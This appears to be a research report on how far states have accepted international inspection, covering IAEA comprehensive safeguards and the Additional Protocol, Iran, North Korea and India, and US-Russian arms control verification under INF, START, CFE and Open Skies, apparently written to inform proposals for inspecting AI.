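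The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reported that three NPT members still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force in June 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, leaving only Equatorial Guinea without one. The IAEA's board first approved an agreement for Equatorial Guinea in 1986 and has now approved another. South Sudan has no agreement either, but it is not a member of the NPT.

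Most of the latecomers had little to inspect. A state with minimal nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol to its agreement, and this protocol suspends most of the detailed requirements. Of the 52 states whose agreements took effect between 2000 and May 2023, 43 had such a protocol by the end of that period. They probably delayed more because the agreements were a low priority than because they opposed them.

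In June 2025, 99 of the 183 comprehensive agreements had a small quantities protocol. Thirteen of those 99 used an old version that exempts the state from the initial report and suspends the agency's right to verify anything there. These 13 states count as having comprehensive safeguards, but in practice they would be near level 0 on the scale.

### What suppliers demanded

NPT members may sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA inspects what they sell. This rule left a gap, because a customer outside the treaty could accept inspectors at the reactor it bought and keep them out of everything else.

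India's 1974 nuclear test persuaded the main exporters to coordinate. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published joint guidelines in 1978, but these required safeguards only on exports and the material made with them. The United States went further that year and passed a law making comprehensive safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports. Other suppliers continued to accept less. In 1992 the whole group made comprehensive safeguards a condition of new supply deals.

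The 1992 rule probably didn't win over the important holdouts, because they had already signed comprehensive agreements when the suppliers agreed on it that April. South Africa's agreement took effect in September 1991, and Argentina and Brazil signed theirs that December, together with their joint inspection agency. Earlier pressure from individual suppliers may have contributed, but domestic politics had also changed. Argentina and Brazil had replaced military rulers with elected governments, and South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons as apartheid was ending.

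### India, Israel and Pakistan

Three states still hold out despite the rule, and their agreements cover only listed items, as agreements did in the 1960s. The IAEA's 2023 list includes one such agreement for Israel and ten for Pakistan, the oldest from March 1962.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, showed the weakness of this arrangement. *IAEA and International Safeguards* points out that India had some facilities under IAEA safeguards at the time, but not those that produced the plutonium. Inspectors could truthfully report that nobody had diverted material from the listed sites, even though a weapons programme was going on elsewhere.

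Suppliers have also made exceptions. China sold reactors to Pakistan, which brought further safeguards agreements into force for them in 2007, 2011 and 2017. China argues that these sales continue a deal it made before joining the suppliers' group. The group exempted India in 2008, after India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones.

Diplomatic pressure on Israel has had little effect. A United Nations background paper (2025) cites an IAEA resolution that Israel had not fully accepted by 1988. In 2025 the agency's members adopted another resolution urging every state in the Middle East to accept full safeguards. Egypt proposed it and 120 countries backed it, according to Gulf Times' *IAEA adopts resolution on safeguards for all nuclear facilities in Middle East*.

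### North Korea

North Korea shows that a state can bargain over accepting safeguards and later withdraw its acceptance. It joined the NPT in December 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors, but for years it refused to conclude a safeguards agreement while American nuclear weapons remained in South Korea. The United States withdrew the weapons in 1991, and the safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992.

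Material accounting exposed a problem within months. North Korea declared it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples indicated several operations. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the next month announced it would leave the NPT, but suspended its withdrawal shortly before the withdrawal took effect. It left the IAEA itself on 13 June 1994, after the agency's board had found it in breach of its agreement and suspended most technical cooperation, as Wikiwand's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency* records.

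A deal with the United States that October partly restored inspections. North Korea froze its plutonium production and let inspectors monitor the freeze in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. In 2007, after conducting one nuclear test, it readmitted them as part of another deal for aid, but it expelled them again in 2009.

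The model agreement lasts only as long as a state belongs to the NPT, and a member can leave with three months' notice. The IAEA still counts North Korea among the states with agreements in force, even though it cannot inspect anything there. That is why the IAEA reported applying safeguards in 190 of the 191 states with agreements in 2024.

### How much of the growth was voluntary?

States chose to join the NPT, but the inspections came with it, so the 185 agreements do not represent 185 separate decisions to invite inspectors. Some states also joined under pressure. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while the United States and Canada were using reactor sales and finance as leverage.

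Measured against the treaty's membership, acceptance looks almost universal. The NPT has 186 members without recognised nuclear-weapon status, if North Korea still counts, and 185 of them have brought an agreement into force:

185 ÷ 186 ≈ 99%

A more demanding calculation leaves out states with small quantities protocols, for which acceptance cost little. In June 2025 that left 84 states with comprehensive agreements. Adding the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, along with India, Israel and Pakistan, brings in the eight that have nuclear programmes but never accepted inspection of all their peaceful material:

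84 ÷ (84 + 8) ≈ 91%

Even this overstates what a nuclear-armed state would accept. The eight states without a comprehensive agreement all have nuclear weapons. North Korea, the ninth nuclear-armed state, is among the 84 only because the IAEA still lists its agreement. South Africa accepted comprehensive safeguards only after it had dismantled its bombs. None of today's nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, allows inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material under a comprehensive agreement.

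## How many states accepted stronger nuclear inspections when they were optional?

About three-quarters of the states without nuclear weapons have accepted the Additional Protocol to their IAEA safeguards agreements. NPT members can refuse the Protocol but not a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the Protocol's uptake is better evidence of what governments agree to when they have a choice.

### What Iraq had hidden

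Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and checked the fuel Iraq had declared. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment and had separated a few grams of plutonium without reporting it. Iraq was also building enrichment plants at sites it had never declared. After the war the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and they soon found most of the programme.

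In 1993 the IAEA began a review and sorted the possible remedies by whether it already had the legal power to use them. It could take environmental samples wherever its inspectors already had access, but it needed new consent from each state to enter other buildings or demand information about factories that handled no uranium. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a model text for the powers that needed consent.

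The protocol stayed optional because a safeguards agreement is a contract, which the agency cannot rewrite alone. The NPT predates the protocol, and amending the treaty to require it would need the approval of all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, among others. According to the IAEA, a state with a comprehensive agreement can accept the protocol only in full.

### What the protocol added

States that accept the protocol declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear waste, every building on a nuclear site, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. A private company that makes centrifuge parts but never touches uranium can therefore come under international inspection.

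Inspectors also gain "complementary access", which lets them visit sites to check that a state's declaration is complete. They must give at least 24 hours' notice in most cases, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2021). They can examine records, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for dust. A laboratory can tell from a few microscopic particles whether someone has enriched uranium there, even after a clean-up.

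The agency can also take samples at places the state never declared, but sampling over a wide area needs approval from the IAEA's board. A state may shield commercial secrets during visits, and if it cannot grant access to an undeclared place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. The protocol is therefore level 4 on the 0-to-4 scale, but weaker than a challenge inspection that a state has no right to refuse.

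A state that accepts the Additional Protocol can end up with fewer routine inspections. The IAEA can usually reduce them once it is satisfied that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion". In June 2026 the European Union said that 75 states had this conclusion and that evaluations were continuing for another 63. Reaching it can take more than a decade. Morocco's protocol took effect in 2011, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion for it in 2024.

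### The uptake curve

The table below uses the entry-into-force dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), updated with later announcements. It includes nuclear-armed states, whose protocols are mostly narrower than other states'.

| Date | Protocols in force | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 11 | 11 |
| End of 2005 | 59 | 48 |
| End of 2010 | 102 | 43 |
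| End of 2015 | 125 | 23 |
| End of 2020 | 136 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 144 | 8 |
| June 2026 | at least 146 | 2 |

The early figures are slightly low because several countries had their own protocols before joining the one that covers the European Union, and the IAEA now lists only the later date. Rediff reported 89 ratifications in January 2009, but the dates on the IAEA's list give a total of 84.

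For states without nuclear weapons, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* gives 137 of 188, or 73%, at the end of 2024. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines followed in 2025, and Guinea and Somalia in 2026:

140 ÷ 188 ≈ 74%

Uptake has slowed, partly because fewer states remain without a protocol, but also because those states have become less likely to bring one into force. Of the 95 states with no protocol in force at the end of 2010, 23 (24%) brought one into force in the next five years. From 2016 to 2020, 11 of the remaining 72 (15%) did so, though two of them, Croatia and the United Kingdom, were only replacing earlier protocols. From 2021 to June 2025, 8 of 61 (13%) did so. The states most willing to accept a protocol went first, so a forecast based on the early trend would have been much too high.

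Few states sign the protocol and then fail to ratify it. At the end of 2024, 12 of the 155 signatories (8%) had not brought it into force. For some treaties in the Uppsala data, the gap is about a quarter. Most governments that object to the protocol never sign it.

### Does the rate fall when nuclear activity matters?

In June 2025, the Additional Protocol was in force in 71 of the 84 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no small quantities protocol (the add-on for states with minimal nuclear material). The other 13 were Algeria, Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Malaysia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka, Syria, Tunisia and Venezuela.

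| Group | Accepted | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-nuclear-armed states (June 2026) | 140 | 188 | 74% |
| States with a small quantities protocol (June 2025) | 67 | 99 | 68% |
| States with a comprehensive agreement and no such protocol (June 2025) | 71 | 84 | 85% |
| Non-nuclear-armed states running power reactors (June 2025) | 20 | 24 | 83% |
| Non-nuclear-armed states with enrichment plants (before June 2025) | 3 | 6 | 50% |

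States with substantial nuclear activity accepted the protocol more often than states with almost none. Many of the states that did not accept it probably considered it a low priority, because a poor country with no reactor gains little from the protocol and still has to draft laws and find officials to run it.

The acceptance rate was lower among states with enrichment plants, the technology that brings a state closest to a bomb. Of six such states, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands accepted the protocol, while Argentina, Brazil and Iran did not have it in force. Six states are too few for a precise rate, but the 85% figure is a poor guide to what states with enrichment plants will accept.

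Adding the eight nuclear-armed states that never accepted comprehensive safeguards, and counting their partial protocols as refusals, gives 71 of 92, or 77%.

Some groups of states also accept far more often than others. All 26 non-nuclear-armed members of the European Union have the protocol, but they share a single text, so these are hardly 26 independent decisions. Leaving them out lowers the overall rate from 74% to 70%. In the Arab League, 11 of 22 members (50%) have accepted. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of regional politics from that of wealth or alliances, though the low Arab figure fits the reasons some of those governments give for not accepting.

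### Why the main holdouts refuse

Brazil objects to stronger inspections partly on grounds of fairness. Its 2008 defence strategy rejected further NPT restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. It also has secrets to protect. In 2004 it put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, and inspectors had to agree on a way to check the uranium without seeing the machines. Wider access could also expose some of its work on a submarine reactor.

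Argentina has little reason to accept the Additional Protocol without Brazil. The two countries inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC, as Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) notes, and both argue that this gives extra assurance. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it accepted regional arrangements such as ABACC as a temporary substitute. That exception removed much of the commercial pressure on both countries to accept the protocol.

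Egypt will not take on new obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. It is building four Russian-designed power reactors under its comprehensive safeguards agreement, so refusing the Additional Protocol has not kept it from buying them.

Saudi Arabia has wanted to keep the option of enriching uranium, and its crown prince said in 2018 that it would seek a bomb if Iran got one. In July 2026 the country signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that does not require the protocol. Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, argued that other measures in preparation come close to the protocol. But The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspections at two hours' notice would apply only at declared sites. That is a strong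 version of level 3, but it would leave open the gap that Iraq exploited.

The United Arab Emirates got less favourable terms. Its 2009 agreement with the United States required the country to accept the protocol, which took effect there in December 2010, and ruled out enrichment. The United States was the supplier in both deals, so the terms probably differed because of how hard it was willing to press each time.

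### An exemption that most states gave up

Adoption of the revised small quantities protocol is a second measure of voluntary acceptance. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original 1974 text was a weakness because it exempted states from initial reports and inspections. The board approved a revised text that restores both requirements and excludes any state that has a nuclear facility or plans one. States with the old text could keep it, so the agency had to ask each of them to switch.

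By June 2025, 86 states had the revised text and 13 the original, according to the IAEA. That is 87%, but some of the 86 joined later and never had the exemption. Only 53 states brought comprehensive agreements into force between 2000 and June 2025, so at most 53 of the 86 can have started with the revised text. At least 33 therefore gave up the old one:

33 ÷ (33 + 13) ≈ 72%

The true share is between 72% and 87%, or a little higher including states that dropped the protocol altogether. Bolivia and Saudi Arabia dropped it in 2024, and Saudi Arabia had a research reactor under construction.

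This change required little of governments. A state could usually make it by exchanging letters with the agency, and most had almost nothing to inspect. Even so, it took 20 years to reach this level of acceptance. The agency no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for states that keep the original text, so those states lose its yearly assurance that their nuclear material is in peaceful use. Six states amended or dropped the original text in the year to June 2025.

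### Iran accepts twice and stops twice

Iran has had a comprehensive agreement since May 1974. After its secret work was exposed in 2002, it faced possible referral to the Security Council. In October 2003 it promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. It signed in December and began applying the protocol voluntarily, without waiting for parliament to ratify it.

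That first period lasted just over two years. In February 2006, after the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, Iran stopped applying the protocol. It continued to allow the inspections its comprehensive agreement required, and expanded enrichment despite UN sanctions.

In the JCPOA of July 2015, Iran agreed to apply the protocol again in exchange for relief from sanctions. It would do so provisionally at first and seek ratification after eight years. Iran also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it, both for 15 years. Inspectors could monitor its uranium mines for 25 years and its production of centrifuge parts for 20.

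The deal also set a deadline for disputes over access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days, an eight-member commission had seven days to decide by at least five votes, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, the European Union and the three European governments could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran thus gave up the veto that the United States and China would each keep under Scher and colleagues' draft on AI.

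Iran applied the protocol from 16 January 2016. During this period, inspectors used complementary access, an optional power under the protocol, to find uranium particles that routine inspections had missed at places Iran had not declared. Grossi later listed three such places in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. The findings became one of the main disputes between Iran and the agency.

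The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019. In December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, parliament passed a law requiring the government to end the extra access unless sanctions were lifted. Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021. The IAEA's cameras kept recording for a time, though Iran held the footage, and in June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras. Inspectors could still visit declared enrichment plants, so Iran had moved from level 4 back to level 3.

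### From reduced access to almost none

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its comprehensive agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law restricting cooperation.

The two sides agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the deal after the European governments triggered "snapback", the JCPOA's procedure for restoring earlier UN sanctions. Another war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA (2026) reports that it stopped all fieldwork in Iran that month and resumed only in early June, with one inspection at the Bushehr power plant.

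Diplomacy did not restore the rest. On 10 June, the IAEA's board voted 21 to 3 to demand a full account of Iran's enriched uranium (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure*, 2026). Later that month, the United States and Iran signed an interim accord but immediately disagreed about inspections. Grossi said that complying with the accord required access, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant it (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

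In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in two decades, according to Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026). China and Russia can veto new sanctions there. Grossi told the Council in late October that inspectors still needed access to about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

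Iran blames the attacks for the lost monitoring. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued in November that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. This explanation is plausible for the bombed sites, where safety is a real problem and inspection reports could help an attacker choose targets. It does not explain the 2021 cut, which came before the attacks and which Iran linked to sanctions.

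### How reversible is optional acceptance?

No state has withdrawn from an Additional Protocol after bringing it into force. By the end of 2024 those protocols had been in force for a combined total of about 2,400 years. When an event has never happened in *n* trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its rate at about 3 ÷ *n*:

3 ÷ 2,400 ≈ 0.13% per state per year

This makes ratified acceptance look nearly permanent, but most of those years come from states that had no dispute with the inspectors. The model text also has no exit clause, so a state that wanted to withdraw from it might have to withdraw from the NPT as well.

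Iran never ratified, and leaving was easy. It applied the protocol for about seven years in total and stopped twice:

2 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 28% per year

That rate comes from one country in an unusually bitter dispute, so it is too high for provisional acceptance in general. Ghana, Iraq and Libya also applied the protocol before it took effect, and all three later brought it into force. One reversal among four states suggests a risk of about 25%, with very wide uncertainty. For a state in open conflict with the governments demanding inspections, a reasonable guess seems to be a chance near 50% that provisional access ends within a decade.

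Ratifying the Additional Protocol would probably have made it harder for Iran to cut inspections in 2021, but it might not have kept inspectors at the bombed sites. Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement was legally binding throughout, and the European Union insists that Iran cannot suspend it, but inspectors still lost access to those sites.

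## Have nuclear-armed states opened their own facilities?

All five recognised nuclear-weapon states let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian sites, though only a few, and these inspections continue. For about thirty years, the United States and Russia also sent officers to inspect each other's missile bases, bomber bases and army units. Those inspections gave much more access than the IAEA gets, but they have ended.

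### The 1967 offer

During the NPT negotiations, West German and Japanese companies complained that their American competitors would face no inspections. President Johnson replied in December 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect every nuclear facility in the United States except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer a few days later.

The United States offered inspections to make the treaty look fairer. It was openly making bombs elsewhere, so it had no need to divert material from a power station, and inspecting one would prove little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* still gives the commercial reason for accepting inspections, which is to show other countries that safeguards will not put their plants at an economic disadvantage.

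Putting the offer into effect took 13 years. The United States signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1977, and it entered into force in December 1980. It works as follows:

1. Federal agencies review each civilian facility and exclude any with direct national security significance.
2. Congress reviews the list, and the State Department sends it to the IAEA.
3. The IAEA selects facilities from the list, either for inspection or only for reports on their nuclear material.
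4. The government has 45 days to supply design information on a selected facility, and must also send an inventory of its material.

Many of these facilities belong to private companies, which are not parties to the agreement, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the duties into regulations that its licence holders must follow. According to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, NRC staff attend each inspection, and the company provides escorts and records. The design papers contain no classified information, and federal agencies decide case by case how to hand over trade secrets.

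By December 2020, more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities had been on the list at some point. The IAEA had inspected 12 of them since 1980:

12 ÷ 250 ≈ 5%

It had selected none for inspection since 2010, and four were only sending reports.

This low rate doesn't show that the United States refused inspections. The IAEA has a limited budget and learns little by inspecting a country that can legally make nuclear weapons. It mostly picks plants that trade internationally, that let it practise methods it needs in other countries, or that Washington asks it to inspect. But the United States controls the list. The agreement, as quoted in the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, lets Washington "add facilities to or remove facilities from that list as it deems appropriate".

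### Five offers, ten facilities

The other nuclear-weapon states then made their own offers. The 2024 figures in this table come from the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026).

| State | In force since | What the state lists | Under safeguards in 2024 | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1978 (new agreement at the end of 2020) | All civilian material, with national security exclusions | 1 enrichment plant, 2 stores | 2004 (new text at the end of 2020), limited access |
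| United States | 1980 | All facilities without direct national security significance | 1 store | 2009, access close to the standard text |
| France | 1981 | Material that France designates; 17 facilities in 2024 | 1 enrichment, 1 reprocessing and 1 fuel plant | 2004, limited access |
| Russia | 1985 | Civilian facilities that Russia designates | 1 store | 2007, no complementary access |
| China | 1989 | Civilian facilities that China designates | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | 2002, no complementary access |

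That makes ten facilities in five countries, out of more than 1,300 facilities and other locations where the IAEA worked that year. The five countries together have about 250 working power reactors, well over half the world's total, but only one was under IAEA safeguards.

The IAEA does not publish how often it visits these sites, but two of the governments give some figures. Inspectors made 10 visits to the three French plants in 2024 and spent 61 person-days there. Britain's nuclear regulator reported 37 inspections. So the IAEA properly inspects the plants it selects, though it selects very few.

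Euratom inspectors also check France's civilian plants, as they did Britain's until it left the European Union. Its departure required new agreements with the IAEA, and Britain chose to offer roughly what it had offered before. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* says Britain still makes its civilian fuel-cycle facilities and material available for the IAEA to select for inspection.

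The Additional Protocols vary more than the basic offers. The American protocol gives inspectors "complementary access", the right to visit places beyond those they routinely inspect, on terms close to those for states without nuclear weapons. However, the United States can exclude anything that touches national security. A 2006 US law also requires officials to get the owner's consent or a warrant before taking inspectors into a private site. Russia and China supply information under their protocols but do not allow such visits.

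All five agreements are therefore around level 2 on the 0-to-4 scale, and the American protocol goes somewhat higher at civilian sites. None of the five states has ended its arrangement. By late 2026 the agreements, counting Britain's two as one, had been in force for a combined total of nearly 220 years, so the rule of thumb for events that have never happened gives an upper limit of:

3 ÷ 220 ≈ 1.4% per state per year

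The durability of these agreements is less impressive than it looks, because a government that can remove a facility from its list has little reason to leave. The IAEA allows for such removals in its yearly finding for these states, which is that the material at selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or that the state withdrew it as the agreement permits.

### India divides its nuclear programme

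India had stronger commercial reasons to accept inspectors. It had been largely shut out of international nuclear trade since the 1970s, and by 2007 its reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. In July 2005, it agreed with the United States to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the IAEA. In return, the United States would try to lift the trade restrictions.

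India published its separation plan in March 2006. Of 22 power reactors that it had built or was building, it promised to put 14 under safeguards by 2014:

14 ÷ 22 ≈ 64%

India chose which 14. It kept eight reactors outside, along with a fast breeder reactor that could produce plutonium well suited to weapons, and reserved the right to decide whether each future reactor would be civilian or military. The safeguards agreement took effect in May 2009. In 2024 the IAEA's list for India had 11 power reactors, three fuel plants and two stores. (The list counts facilities, and twin reactors may share an entry, which could explain why it shows fewer than 14.)

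Unlike the five recognised nuclear powers, India cannot remove a reactor from its safeguards list at will. Safeguards end only if India and the IAEA jointly find that the reactor is no longer usable for nuclear work. But the preamble to India's safeguards agreement says it may take undefined "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies fail. India's Additional Protocol, in force since July 2014, resembles Russia's and China's and does not provide for complementary access.

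Critics of the deal objected that inspecting part of a programme does not limit the rest, because fuel imported for the 14 inspected reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for the uninspected ones, and possibly for bombs. That objection seems right, and India's 1974 test had already shown the same weakness.

### An inspection system that nobody used

The IAEA came closest to inspecting weapons material at length in the Trilateral Initiative, a joint project with the United States and Russia from 1996 to 2002. After the Cold War, both countries had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their shrinking arsenals needed. In 1993 the United States put 10 tonnes of its surplus uranium and two tonnes of its surplus plutonium, stored at its weapons complex, under voluntary IAEA safeguards, but it could have withdrawn the material at any time. The Trilateral Initiative sought commitments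 that neither country could reverse.

The main difficulty was secrecy. The shape and exact composition of a warhead part are classified, and the NPT forbids helping other states build bombs, which in practice rules out showing such details to an international inspector. *The Trilateral Initiative* describes how the project dealt with this. Its author, Shea, ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout.

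The three parties first agreed to accept classified shapes without proof that they came from warheads, and to check only that each container held a significant amount of weapons-grade plutonium. This was easier than requiring proof that an object was a real warhead component, or following each warhead from the moment it left its missile.

They then designed an "information barrier". Radiation detectors would take full measurements of a sealed container, but the inspector would see only "pass" or "fail" on three tests:

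- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is it weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240?
- Is its mass above an agreed minimum?

To decide how many containers to sample, the group assumed that a country taking back about 1% of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change. It also planned how to follow the material through a conversion plant. Inspectors would check what entered and left, and look inside once a year to make sure no warhead parts were accumulating.

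By November 2001 the two governments had almost agreed on a model legal text. They had largely settled the arrangements for first use at two sites, a store at Mayak in Russia and another at Savannah River in South Carolina. The working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would keep the IAEA from doing the job. (A later conference paper, *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), counts 98 joint events over the six years.)

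Neither country concluded an agreement to use the system. Shea blames politics. President Bush's new administration did not support the disarmament agenda that NPT members had agreed in 2000, which included the initiative, and President Putin was less interested than his predecessor. A separate deal in 2000, in which the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, had also drawn attention away. In 2002 the two governments declared the project a success and closed it. They had only been studying inspections, so they could stop without breaking any obligation to accept them.

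Solving the technical problem was evidently not enough. The solution still matters for proposals to inspect secret sites, because it weakens the claim that inspectors must see something to check it.

### Thirteen years outside two missile factories

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. On 1 July 1988 the two sides opened 26 facilities in the United States and Western Europe and 126 in the Soviet Union to each other's inspectors (Los Angeles Times, 1988). They carried out more than 150 inspections in the first eight weeks, mainly to count the missiles and equipment each side had declared. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of the banned missiles.

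After that, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five:

(20 × 3) + (15 × 5) + (10 × 5) = 185 visits per side

A factory at Votkinsk, some 1,000 km inside Russia, needed a different arrangement. It had built the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still building the similar-looking SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The United States therefore wanted to check everything leaving the factory that was large enough to be an SS-20. The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors stay there permanently, with scales and an X-ray machine that could image a missile inside its canister. The X-ray machine caused the most serious dispute at the site, which the two sides settled by changing how inspectors used the machine.

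In exchange, the Soviet Union could monitor an American plant, and it chose Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah. The privately owned factory was still operating, and had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until June 1987. According to an official history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists website, the US government's new On-Site Inspection Agency worked with Hercules to put a two-mile double fence around the 185-acre site, and all employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and on protecting secrets. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through the fence each week. Soviet inspectors could watch every vehicle leave, but could measure its cargo only if the vehicle was big enough to carry a Pershing's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres wide. American escorts went everywhere with the inspectors.

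The treaty bound only the two governments, so the United States had to arrange access to Hercules. The company presumably found it hard to refuse because it worked on government missile programmes. The American general in charge praised its cooperation but said the start had been difficult. Private companies also helped carry out inspections. Hughes Technical Services supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk under a $1.8 million contract.

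The treaty had no end date, but its inspection rights expired, and monitoring at both factories stopped on 31 May 2001, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it no longer had any right under the treaty to inspect. Russia denied the charge and in January 2019 displayed what it said was the missile, but American officials stayed away because they did not think a static display could establish its range. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August.

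### Counting warheads under START and New START

START I, signed in July 1991, limited long-range missiles and bombers and the warheads assigned to them. Inspections began in 1995. Over the life of the treaty, Americans carried out more than 600 inspections in the former Soviet Union, and Russians carried out more than 400 in the United States. START also let Russia monitor the gates of a second privately owned rocket plant in Utah, run by Thiokol, and let American monitors stay at Votkinsk after the INF inspections ended. The Americans left Votkinsk when START expired in December 2009, after 21 years there.

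New START replaced it in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. It dropped the permanent factory monitors, and each country could make 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted the warheads on it, while covers hid their design. The two countries made 328 inspections in all. Nine full years of the quota would come to:

18 × 2 × 9 = 324

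They therefore used virtually every visit they were entitled to, even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and relations became much worse.

Both sides suspended visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. When Washington tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia closed its sites to inspectors. *FACTBOX*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, repeats Moscow's explanation that flight bans, visa problems and blocked payments kept Russian inspectors out of the United States and gave the Americans an advantage. Washington denied that its sanctions prevented Russian visits. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia said it would respect the limits.

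President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits after the treaty expired. President Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said, "If it expires, it expires" (The Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). It expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). That period ended in August without a new treaty, and a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China.

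New START's expiry also removed some protection for satellites. Treaties between Washington and Moscow usually included promises not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) counts ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment in the Uppsala data, all in bilateral treaties. Both countries can still watch each other from space, but New START no longer forbids either from making that harder.

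### Opening army bases and airspace

Two further treaties covered the rest of Europe. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990 by the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, capped tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters from the Atlantic to the Urals. Each state declared where its units were and what they had. The number of short-notice visits it had to accept depended on how many units it declared. Members destroyed more than 50,000 weapons and carried out several thousand inspections.

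A CFE member could also ask to search a given area for undeclared equipment. The host could refuse, so even this unusually open treaty did not fully reach level 4.

Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in December 2007. It complained that NATO countries had not ratified the treaty's 1999 update, and NATO countries answered that Russia had not withdrawn its troops from Georgia and Moldova as promised. NATO members kept trying to inspect Russian units for four years, then stopped supplying data to Russia in 2011. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the United States and its allies then suspended the treaty.

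The Open Skies Treaty, in force from January 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's whole territory. The host could not close an area for reasons of national security, so the flights covered military bases, weapons laboratories and private factories. Members made more than 1,500 flights. The flights could photograph only what was visible from above, and the richest members had satellites that could do much the same.

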